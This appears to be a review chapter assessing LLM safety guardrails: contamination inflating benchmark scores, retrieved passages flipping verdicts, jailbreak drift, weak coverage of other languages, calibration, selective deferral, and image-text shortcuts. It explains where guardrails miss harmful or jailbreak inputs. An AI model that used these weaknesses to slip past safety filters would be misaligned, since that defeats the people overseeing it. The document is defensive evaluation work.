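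*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Young recommends choosing guardrails by the size of this drop.

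Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because 62% of the public prompts are unsafe, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guardrail that called every prompt safe would get 38% of the public prompts right and 7% of the new ones, a drop caused entirely by the different proportions of unsafe prompts. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of recall on each set. The table gives ranges because it is unknown how many of the ten safe new prompts each guardrail judged correctly.

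| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

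Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy drops by 26 points, but its recall barely changes because it misses nearly four-fifths of the unsafe prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B catches about half of them in both sets and also misclassifies 34% of the safe prompts. Random guessing would show no gap between the sets, so a small gap is not a reason to choose a guardrail. The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 are real.

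Young favors contamination as the explanation, meaning that the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the training data. This is plausible because two online collections of jailbreak prompts supply 700 of the 800 unsafe public prompts, and developers do train on such collections. If Qwen3Guard's developers did, its 91% score partly reflects memorization. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

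The new prompts are also harder to classify. Most public prompts ask for something plainly harmful, while the new ones are worded more mildly and often give a plausible reason for the request. A guardrail trained on neither set would probably do worse on the new one.

Some labels are also doubtful. One new prompt asks for a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family, and another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Judging by Young's totals, both count as unsafe, although neither fits a typical guardrail's harm categories. A guardrail that allows them is applying its own policy correctly, so this part of the fall comes from a policy shift.

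A cleaner experiment would use new prompts that are as explicit as the public ones and labeled under each guardrail's own categories. If Qwen3Guard still caught 90%, contamination would be a poor explanation for its drop in performance.

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim of contamination. They tested ProtectAI v2, an open detector with 184 million parameters, and found an F1 of 1.000 on 50 items that overlap with public data and 0.000 on 200 JailbreakBench prompts, which they describe as unseen. They attribute the difference to memorisation.

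ProtectAI v2 probably scored zero simply because it was built to detect prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions, whereas the harmful half of JailbreakBench consists of plain requests. Fomin likewise found that it caught 0% of harmful requests. The zero also can't be the best F1 over all thresholds, as the paper's table labels it, because flagging all 200 prompts would give 0.667. Young counts JailbreakBench as a public dataset, so whether its prompts are unseen depends on the model.

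### When the software adds documents

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and adds the results to the user's question. A guardrail that reads the combined text gets a much longer input, most of it retrieved text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models by adding five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions and counting how often the verdict changed.

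On average, 10.9% of the verdicts on questions changed. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% across guardrails, and 72% of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable. About 90% of its changes were for the worse, so its miss rate on harmful questions rose by roughly 19 percentage points. For output filters, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The replies had no labels, so the researchers judged 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% of those were for the worse.

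Adding one passage changed the verdicts almost as much as adding ten, so length is probably not the main cause. Random passages caused fewer changes than relevant ones for some guardrails and more for others. Raising the reasoning effort and explaining the added context in the prompt helped only slightly.

The experiment has no placebo like the spacing change in Demirkiran and Ernstberger's test, so it can't separate the effect of the documents from that of any trivial edit. The direction of the changes is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every question was harmful and random changes to the verdicts of a guardrail that is usually right would mostly make them wrong. Llama Guard 4's result is large and one-sided enough that this matters little, but the average may include a lot of noise.

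Operators can easily work around this problem for questions by screening the user's message before adding the documents and screening the documents separately. Replies are harder to handle because whether a reply is acceptable may depend on what the documents contain.

The fixed text around a message can also affect a guardrail's accuracy. Young put the same prompts into seven instruction templates, and ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, while Qwen3Guard 8B's varied by only one percentage point.

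### Drift over time

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary ones, dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it unchanged on the next nine, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Weekly retraining prevented nearly all of this, and after the first month it needed no human labels. Each week the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary prompts, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4.2% for the unchanged one. Retraining on perfect human labels did no better.

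Self-training works only if the detector starts out good and the drift is slow. When Piet and colleagues labelled one week of data instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 0.2% for one retrained on human labels. A sudden change would be worse, because the detector would mislabel the new prompts and then learn from its errors. Self-training also doesn't help when the rules change, because the detector would keep labelling under the old policy. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that *p*(*y* | *x*) stays fixed.

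The study's data probably make the problem look easier than it is. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from websites and forums that collect them, and the ordinary prompts came from a chatbot's logs, so a detector could do well by recognising the source. The jailbreaks also date from 2023, and the study assumes that their writers weren't trying to get past this detector. People who try to evade a guardrail change their inputs faster and more deliberately, so results on ordinary drift are closer to a best case.

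### Other languages

Scores can fall much more between languages than over time. *Lost in Localization* (2025) tested 13 safety systems on RabakBench, a set of texts in Singlish (the English of Singapore), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. WildGuard, which averages an F1 of 86 on English benchmarks, scored 47, though part of that fall may be due to differences between the tests other than language. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail scored 66.5 in Singlish, 18.5 in Malay and less than 1 in Chinese and Tamil, which means that it caught almost nothing in those two languages.

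Training on more languages helps. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail trained on English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 on prompts was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 in the other languages. In *CREST* (2025), scores on languages that had little available text and were not in the training data were close to those on the training languages. However, when *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tested guardrails on African languages, every model family did best in the English condition.

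Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers built the test. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual data behind guardrails such as PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard are largely machine-translated English safety data. A translated test item keeps its English label and usually its English subject matter. It can show whether a guardrail recognises the same harms in another language, but not whether the guardrail recognises local slurs or rules.

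Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, therefore built a benchmark without translation. They extracted rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions, in the original languages, and had language models use the rules to write test items in those languages. The benchmark tests an input shift and a policy shift together, as a company would meet them when entering a new country. Five language models labeled the items, and an item was kept only if at least four agreed. Native speakers who labeled a sample matched the official labels 81.6% of the time, so the last few points of F1 on such a benchmark may be weak evidence of how well a guardrail would satisfy local readers.

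### How far broader training carries

The most common fix is to widen the training data so that fewer inputs are unfamiliar. The first version of GuardNet, a small detector, had an F1 of 0.46 on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Adding data in more languages and on more kinds of attack raised this to 0.87 without changing the network. Stronger regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from memorising its training data, added only about 0.05. When the developers had to remove some sources for licensing reasons, F1 fell by about 0.16, and longer training recovered 0.02 of that.

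The final version still scored 0.714 on JailbreakBench, not far above the 0.667 it would get by flagging everything. Broad data helped where the added examples resembled the test data, and much less elsewhere. *ExpGuard* applies the same approach to specialised language, with training data on harmful prompts and replies in finance, medicine and law.

*UniGuard* broadens the formats in its training data rather than the subjects. Its developers took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one in three forms: a longer conversation, a log of an AI agent's actions, and a log of several agents working together. With the original prompt and reply, this gives up to five views of each case. A leak of private data, for example, can appear as a user's request or as a single step in a long log of tool use.

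They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on a sum of three losses:

*L* = *L*(classification) + *α* · *L*(contrastive) + *L*(calibration)

The classification loss rewards the correct verdict on each view. The contrastive loss works on the list of numbers *z* that the model computes for each view. For a view *i* and another view *j* of the same case with the same label, it is

−log [ exp(*zᵢ* · *zⱼ* / *τ*) / Σₐ exp(*zᵢ* · *zₐ* / *τ*) ]

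where the sum runs over the other views in the training batch, and *τ* is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar views from dissimilar ones. The loss is small when the two views of the case have similar *z* and the views of other cases do not. This pushes the model to represent the case rather than the format.

The calibration loss compares the model's confidence in its verdict on one view of a case with the average probability it gives to the correct label on the other views. If the model is 0.95 confident in its verdict on an agent log but the other views average 0.60, the loss penalises the excess of 0.35, less a small allowance. It penalises an excess more heavily than an equal shortfall because an overconfident verdict can let harm through automatically, while an underconfident one can go to a human reviewer.

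The developers tested UniGuard on three benchmarks whose formats did not appear in its training data. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, and the middle column shows a model trained on the same views with only the classification loss.

| Benchmark | Material | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Classification loss only | Full UniGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Long logs of agents' actions | 9.8 | 46.7 | 66.4 |
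| PolicyGuardBench | Behaviour judged against a supplied policy | 4.3 | 55.0 | 64.8 |
| DynaBench | Behaviour judged against a supplied policy | 56.7 | 65.5 | 74.9 |

Of the average 45-point gain, about 32 points come from training on the new views with an ordinary loss, and the other 13 come from the two extra losses. The calibration loss barely affects F1, but without it the expected calibration error is about 22 points higher. On eight tests with ordinary prompts and replies, F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average, so the model kept its original skill.

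The gains on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench are hard to interpret from F1 alone. The original model's scores of 9.8 and 4.3 mean it caught almost none of the unsafe items. If half the items in a benchmark are unsafe, flagging everything scores 66.7, about the same as UniGuard and GPT-5.2 (66.5) on ATBench. Some of the improvement could therefore come from flagging more items, and recall and false-positive rates would show how much.

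Still, UniGuard's results vary less across benchmarks than those of guardrails built for one format. PolicyGuard-4B, for example, scores 87.6 on PolicyGuardBench and 7.1 on ATBench. The UniGuard paper claims only that the model carries over to new formats, not to new kinds of harm or new tools. When each type of view was removed in turn from the training data, agent logs mattered most, and they are also the views closest to the logs in ATBench. A language model wrote all of those training logs, so real logs, with their errors, odd formatting and long stretches of irrelevant output, could be another input shift.

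## Can a guardrail tell when its verdict is unreliable?

No training set covers every input, so every guardrail will sometimes make mistakes. These mistakes do less damage if the guardrail is less confident when it makes them, because the software can then act on the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to a person or a larger model. For this reason, *UniGuard* describes guardrails as routers that block, pass or defer. Confidence here means the probability the guardrail assigns to its verdict, so a harm score of 0.03 is a safe verdict with 0.97 confidence.

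### Calibration error

A guardrail is well calibrated if about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort *N* verdicts into bins by confidence. They compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence, then average the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts |*B*| in each bin:

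ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *N*) × |accuracy(*B*) − confidence(*B*)|

Suppose a guardrail gives 100 verdicts. The upper bin contains 80 of them, with an average confidence of 0.95, and 68 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.85 and the gap is 0.10. The lower bin contains the other 20, with an average confidence of 0.60, and 13 are correct, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09, or 9%. The guardrail is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, and both gaps increase the ECE because it uses their absolute values.

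A low ECE does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. If 99% of messages are safe, a model that calls every message safe with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its wrong verdicts have the same confidence as its correct ones. For routing, wrong verdicts must also have lower confidence than correct ones.

### How well calibrated are guardrails?

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine guardrails on 12 datasets and found most of them overconfident. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, for example, gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on prompts, for WildGuard, and 11.4% on replies, for MD-Judge.

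On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. More than half of that error must come from correct verdicts given with too little confidence, because a guardrail with that F1 is wrong on at most about 13% of inputs, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If low-confidence verdicts went to human review, reviewers would get needless work.

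Simple corrections helped only a little. Temperature scaling left Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts at 16.1% and lowered WildGuard's from 14.4% to 14.0%. Contextual calibration corrects for the verdict a guardrail favours on empty input. For example, WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. The method helped most guardrails on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE to 24.1%.

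More recently, *Safety Reconstructed* compared 13 guardrails on seven benchmarks. Average ECE ranges from 8.8% for LLaDA-Guard to 25.8% for a small Granite Guardian model. Good classifiers are not always well calibrated. Qwen3Guard 8B is the best of the 13 at ranking unsafe inputs above safe ones, but its ECE is 13.8%, compared with 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a weaker classifier. Qwen3Guard's ECE also varies from 3% on one benchmark to 27% on another. Some of that variation probably comes from a difference in policy, since the evaluators ran it in strict mode.

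Llama Guard 4 has a middling ECE of 12.7%, but its average negative log-likelihood is 1.69, while the other 12 guardrails average between 0.33 and 0.64. Negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct verdict), and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than ECE does. A wrong verdict adds 0.92 to the total at 60% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. Some of Llama Guard 4's mistakes must therefore come with near-total certainty, and a router that relies on confidence would never send those to a reviewer.

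Calibration is worst on unfamiliar formats. Every public guardrail in the *UniGuard* tests had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30% on at least one of the three benchmarks with new formats. UniGuard's training lowered the average ECE on those benchmarks by 35 percentage points but hardly changed it on ordinary prompts and replies. Pinneri and Louizos's consistency training improved calibration for some guardrails and worsened it for others.

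### Recall when false alarms must be rare

Researchers usually calculate F1 at a threshold of 0.5, where many guardrails flag far more harmless messages than an operator could accept. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) therefore measures recall at a 1% false-positive rate, for models that write a rationale before the verdict and for models that don't.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on safety data with written rationales, then ran it with and without the rationale. The rationale improved accuracy, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it cut average recall from 40.0% to 13.8%. The table applies these averages to a million messages, of which 1% are unsafe.

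| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With rationale, threshold 0.5 | 76.9% | 15.3% | 7,690 | 151,470 | 5% |
| With rationale, strict threshold | 13.8% | 1% | 1,380 | 9,900 | 12% |
| Without rationale, strict threshold | 40.0% | 1% | 4,000 | 9,900 | 29% |

The cause is polarised scores. With a rationale, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict was wrong, whereas many scores without a rationale were between 0.3 and 0.7. If 5% of harmless inputs have a harm score above 0.999, a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless inputs must be even higher, and most unsafe inputs will fall below it.

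Chegini and colleagues also cut rationales off after each token and read the score at that point. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the rationale grew. The average over many false alarms rose similarly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because including only harmless inputs that ended with an unsafe verdict guaranteed some rise.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 worked worse than reading the token probability. With QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, stated confidence gave an average recall of 15.5% with a rationale and 10.0% without, compared with 16.8% and 30.6% for token probabilities. On several datasets, stated confidence gave zero recall. Models tend to state a few round numbers, so many inputs get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

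One remedy is to run the model with and without a rationale and average the two scores. Chegini and colleagues report this for hallucination detection, the task of checking whether an answer agrees with its source documents. On a COVID-19 dataset, recall at the 1% limit was 26.6% without a rationale, 70.6% with one and 79.2% for the average. So rationales don't always reduce recall, and averaging may combine the strengths of both modes. But averaging needs the compute of both, and it hasn't yet been shown to work as well for safety verdicts.

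A more recent result on images and text supports the same conclusion. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guardrail, were practically 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own ResponseGuard writes no rationale and has an expected calibration error of 4.3%. The two guardrails have different base models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rationale, though the Llama 3 experiment comes closer.

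### Leaving the doubtful cases to someone else

In selective prediction, a guardrail decides only when its confidence is above a cut-off and abstains otherwise. When ResponseGuard abstained on the least confident half of its test cases, which reduced its coverage (the share of inputs it decides) to 50%, its error rate on the rest was 5.5%, compared with 17.2% on the full set. The half it declined therefore had an error rate of about 29% and contained roughly 14 of every 17 errors.

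This separation is useful, but it leaves half of the cases to a person or a slower model. Ordinary traffic is probably easier than a benchmark, so an operator might reach the same error rate with fewer referrals. The error rate on images was still 8.4% after abstention, about twice the 4.1% on text.

An operator may also want a guarantee that the remaining verdicts are good enough. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study certificates of this kind, which rest on a standard binomial test:

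1. Fix the cut-off and a target, for example that at least 90% of the verdicts above the cut-off are correct.
2. Label *n* new examples above the cut-off and count the errors, *E*.
3. Calculate the probability of *E* or fewer errors if the true error rate were exactly 10%.
4. If that probability is at most 5%, issue the certificate. Otherwise the guardrail must abstain.

With no errors, 29 examples are enough, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. With one error, it takes 46.

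The guarantee is sound, but a good guardrail may not get a certificate if there are too few labelled examples. If the true error rate is 5%, the operator needs 179 labelled examples for an 80% chance of a certificate. Certifying 50 categories of harm separately takes 450 examples each, because the total 5% risk of a wrong certificate is divided among them. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, each category needs 13,407 examples, or about 670,000 in total.

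A stricter target also reduces coverage. The table gives the coverage that Priye and colleagues could certify for two systems.

| System | Target 70% correct | Target 80% | Target 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment moderator, one certificate | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Comment moderator, one for each of 5 policy labels | 100% | 91% | 85% |
| AI agent's tool calls, one certificate | 100% | 79% | 17% |
| AI agent's tool calls, one for each of 4 tool categories | 84% | 41% | 9% |

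Only the comment moderator concerns safety. It judges public comments from Civil Comments, a dataset with toxicity labels. The tool-call test checks whether a call is correct, not whether it is harmful, and the other data cover skin lesions, film ratings and requests to virtual assistants.

Even the moderation result is weak evidence about modern guardrails. The moderator is a logistic regression on word frequencies, and the certificate covers only comments the moderator proposes to block, so it doesn't limit how many toxic comments the moderator misses. The moderator's proposed blocks are right 89% of the time on this data, where 48% of comments are toxic, but they would be right about 31% of the time if only 5% of comments were toxic.

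### When the traffic changes after certification

A certificate holds only while the traffic resembles the labelled examples. Priye and colleagues tested two kinds of change in the traffic on CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, so their numbers may not carry over to guardrails.

In one test of prevalence shift, the share of requests outside the assistant's scope rose to 30%. The share of correct decisions above the old cut-off fell to 75%, below the 90% target. Reweighting the labelled examples to match the exact new mix raised it to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. With an estimated mix, coverage was 68.7%, but only 86.7% of decisions were correct, still below the target.

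The other test left the requests unchanged but turned some confident correct decisions into errors. This changes the relation between input and label, as a policy shift does. Reweighting can't help because the inputs look the same. When 5% of those decisions changed, recalibrating with new labels restored accuracy to 91.3% on the 51.7% of requests the system decided. At 10%, the recalibrated system abstained on every request.

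Monitoring detected such changes slowly. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. An operator who rewrites a policy knows when it changes and can collect new labels before switching over, so monitoring matters more when the meaning of a message shifts without an announcement.

### A second model that checks the verdict

Some guardrails return only a verdict, with no score to threshold, and privacy rules may stop staff from reading the messages. For such cases, *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trains a separate model to predict whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. This model takes the input and the verdict, and learns from public datasets with known correct answers.

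They used 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary prompts, and held out one at a time for testing, as Fomin did. The simplest baseline is to trust every verdict, so its accuracy equals the guardrail's. The table compares that baseline with three versions of the second model: GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples (the best of three variants for each guardrail), a small neural network on text embeddings, and a fine-tuned Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model.

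| Guardrail | Trust every verdict | GPT-5.4 | Small network | Fine-tuned Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 70% | 76% |

The benefit is much smaller for the two better guardrails. With the small network, it is 14 percentage points for Granite Guardian and 1 for gpt-oss-safeguard. With GPT-5.4, it is 26 points for Granite Guardian, compared with 11 and 14 for the two better guardrails.

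Much of this follows from the set-up, because when there are only two possible verdicts, calling one wrong means giving the other. The second model is therefore itself a guardrail. GPT-5.4 ends up at 79–84% whichever guardrail it checks, which suggests that it mostly judges the text afresh. If so, the gain is the difference between GPT-5.4's own performance and the guardrail's. Testing GPT-5.4 on the text alone would show how much the first verdict contributes.

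The three guardrails also have low baseline performance, perhaps because many of the test items are prompt injections, which fall outside the usual harm categories. Most GPT-5.4 variants brought no improvement on OpenOrca, a set of ordinary harmless prompts that is the closest of the datasets to everyday traffic. The gain in practice could therefore be much smaller than the gain in the table.

The second model is also poorly calibrated on new datasets, with an ECE of at least 20%, so its probabilities can't serve as estimates of a guardrail's accuracy, but they are still useful for ranking. If operators tolerated a 10% error rate, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model could accept about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts and refer the rest. A version that saw only a scrambled fingerprint of each message, for stricter privacy, could accept less than 2%.

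GPT-5.4, the most accurate checker, returned only "correct" or "incorrect" in these tests, so it gave no ranking. Faulkner and colleagues measured the error rate at each cut-off on labelled test data. An operator who can't label live traffic would have to choose the cut-off on other data and hope the error rate is similar.

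## What goes wrong when the guardrail must also read images?

A guardrail that accepts images must judge the image, the text and their combined meaning, then return one verdict. A text-only guardrail can't do this, which is why WildGuard blocked none of the harmful requests sent as images. But a guardrail that accepts both images and text may still base its verdict on only one of them.

Most image guardrails are VLMs. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small adapter converts these lists into visual tokens, which the model processes in the same sequence as the words. The picture usually comes first, and the model's internal values for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the values for the picture can't depend on the request. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety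 Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that swapping the request leaves these values unchanged. The last token of the request is the first point at which the model has seen both the picture and the full request, so a guardrail can calculate its score there or start writing its verdict.

### Harm in the combination

In the same study's food example, a user sends a photograph of a dish and asks for either a description or advice on serving it.

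| | "Describe this dish" | "How should I serve this dish?" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh food | Safe | Safe |
| Spoiled food | Safe | Unsafe |

Neither the picture of spoiled food nor the question about serving breaks a rule on its own, but answering that question about that food would be harmful. A guardrail that uses only the picture must treat both spoiled-food cases alike, so it either misses the unsafe one or blocks a harmless description. A guardrail that uses only the words has the same problem with the two serving questions. Each can get at most three of the four cases right, the same number as a guardrail that calls everything safe.

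In other cases one part is harmful by itself, such as a harmful request beside a harmless photograph. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts test sets by these combinations. SIUO contains only pairs whose parts are each safe, while HoliSafe covers five combinations.

### Judging from one input alone

A unimodal shortcut is a rule that predicts the correct label from the picture alone or the text alone, in a test that is supposed to require both. To find such shortcuts, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues checked whether the label still depends on the request once the picture is known, and whether it still depends on the picture once the request is known. In MSSBench, a benchmark of everyday requests in safe and dangerous scenes, each of the 578 pictures they examined appears with several requests but always has the same label, so the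 picture alone is enough to predict it.

Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, looked for similar cues in benchmark files and requests. The first three rows below come from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, and the last two from Barrios and Barrios. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1.0 means a perfect ranking.

| Benchmark | What is enough to predict the label | Result |
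|---|---|---|
| MMSafeAware | Simple pixel statistics | AUROC 1.000 |
| VLGuard | Simple pixel statistics | AUROC 0.989 |
| VSCBench | The picture without the request | AUROC 0.890 |
| MSSBench, chat part | Whether the picture's longer side exceeds 640 pixels | 82.3% accuracy |
| HoliSafe | The request without the picture | AUROC 0.914 |

The size cue in MSSBench is accidental. The benchmark's safe pictures come from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, and its unsafe ones come from the web, where the files were larger. The size rule matches or beats six of the seven commercial models that Barrios and Barrios tested. Only Claude Opus 5.5 does better, at 88.4%. On 88 pairs with matched sizes, the rule falls to 50% while the seven models score between 66.5% and 92.0%, so the models do respond to the scene.

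The VSCBench result is less damning, because hazards are often visible and a good guardrail should recognise them. But almost no picture in VSCBench appears with two different requests, so a high score can't show that a guardrail reads the request.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues paired each of 198 photographs with both a benign and a harmful request, so that the photograph alone could not reveal which requests were harmful. They trained linear probes on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general VLM. A probe given the request and a plain gray square reached an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.939 for one given the request and the photograph, so the wording alone was now enough to identify most harmful requests.

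Their final test is structured like the food table. They built 600 groups of four cases from MSSBench, each combining a safe and a dangerous scene with a request to describe something and a request to act. Only the request to act in the dangerous scene is unsafe. A probe that uses only the image or only the request must give that case the same score as one of the safe cases, so it can rank the unsafe case first in at most half the groups. Probes that used both inputs ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for the smaller SmolVLM2.

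This shows that the models carry information from both inputs, but not that they compute what the inputs mean together. A probe that gave one point for a dangerous scene and one for a request to act would rank the unsafe case first by simple addition, because every other case would get at most one point. When the models processed the picture and the request separately, probes on the combined results still reached 93.0% and 85.9%. The harmless requests also came from a bank of only eight phrasings, which a probe could learn to recognise.

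The information also doesn't reliably reach the end of the network. At the last layer before the model starts its answer, the two scores fell to 83.1% and 55.6%. Probes trained on one public benchmark failed on another, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the probes' rankings are close to random.

### Seeing the danger and still calling it safe

The threshold does explain some other failures. In an example from Barrios and Barrios, a user asks for camera settings to photograph moving trains. Qwen3.5-2B, a small VLM, gives the request an 8.5% probability of being unsafe when the picture shows a rail yard from above, and 26.9% when the photographer is standing on the track. The model ranks the two scenes correctly, but both probabilities fall below the threshold, so it classifies both as safe.

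On 600 such pairs, the model ranked the dangerous scene higher 88.0% of the time but labelled both scenes correctly only 40.0% of the time. Some gap is normal, since random scores can rank half the pairs correctly and label only a quarter of them correctly. But the best single threshold would have raised the model's accuracy on individual scenes from 69.8% to 79.0%. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples. Using a batch's average score as the threshold requires no labels and gave 76.9%, but only because half the scenes were unsafe. The gain is much smaller when unsafe scenes are rare, as they are in ordinary traffic.

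### When the question describes the picture

A benchmark can also make the image unnecessary by repeating its content in the question, so that a safety judge gives the same verdict on an unsafe image-text pair as on the text alone. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this visual safety information leakage in *VLSBench*. For example, if a picture of a gambling site comes with a question about setting up an online gambling site, a guardrail can catch the pair from the question alone.

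They tested this on four benchmarks with Llama Guard 3 Vision as the judge. On SafeBench, the judge labeled 54.8% of the pairs unsafe, and for nearly all of these (54.4% of the total) it also labeled the text alone unsafe. The gap between the two figures was below one percentage point on every benchmark. But the gap would also be small if the judge's labels depended little on the images, which may be the case here. In the image-only tests in *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), it labeled every picture safe.

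The training experiment is better evidence. Hu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM, to refuse harmful requests, using either text examples or image–text pairs. On the leaky benchmark VLSafe, the model gave safe replies 99.6% of the time after text-only training and 99.9% after the best image–text training.

They then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-question pairs that don't leak. GPT-4o rewrote harmful questions until they sounded harmless, and the pictures came from existing collections or an image generator. For example, a question about getting "fast results with this equipment" is paired with a picture of drugs and syringes. On this set, LLaVA gave safe replies 14.0% of the time after text-only training, compared with 35.5% after the best training with images. Text-only training was still useful for Qwen2-VL-7B, which reached 67.4%, compared with 78.4% after training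 with images.

In 2024, GPT-4o gave safe replies to 21.4% of VLSBench and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 49.8%. The benchmark is now much easier. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, report 58.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B without a guardrail and 99.96% with GuardReasoner-Omni screening its inputs. (A different model graded the replies, so the years are only roughly comparable.)

The near-perfect score is weak evidence of a good guardrail, because VLSBench contains only unsafe pairs and a guardrail that blocked everything would score 100%. The table shows the same model's scores on tests that also reward helpfulness. SIUO counts a reply only if it is both safe and useful, and the MSSBench score averages accuracy on safe and unsafe scenes.

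| Guardrail on the input | VLSBench | SIUO | MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.55% | 47.31% | 57.25% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | 99.96% | 18.56% | 62.09% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 59.57% | 41.92% | 58.98% |
| JudiAct | 67.25% | 43.71% | 64.68% |

All eight guardrails in the study lowered the SIUO score when they screened the input. The drop for JudiAct, which He and colleagues built, was only 6 of 167 items and could be due to chance, but GuardReasoner-Omni's drop of 48 items is too large to be due to chance.

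### From photographs to generated images

Many of the images a guardrail receives now come from image generators, which is a kind of input shift. *UnsafeBench* (2024) measured this shift early on, using about 10,000 human-labelled images. The photographs came from LAION-5B, a large web collection, and the generated images came from Lexica, a gallery of output from models such as Stable Diffusion. The generated images differed from the photographs in content and were noisier and more complex. A guardrail trained on photographs could therefore detect a type of harm in photographs but miss it in generated images.

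Newer generators can make images that are harder to tell from photographs. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), human raters judged the realism of images from five generators. For one of them, FLUX.1-dev, they rated 63.3% of the safe images and 30.9% of the harmful ones as clearly realistic. A guardrail for this generator's output needs to handle both harmful images that look like photographs and ones that don't.

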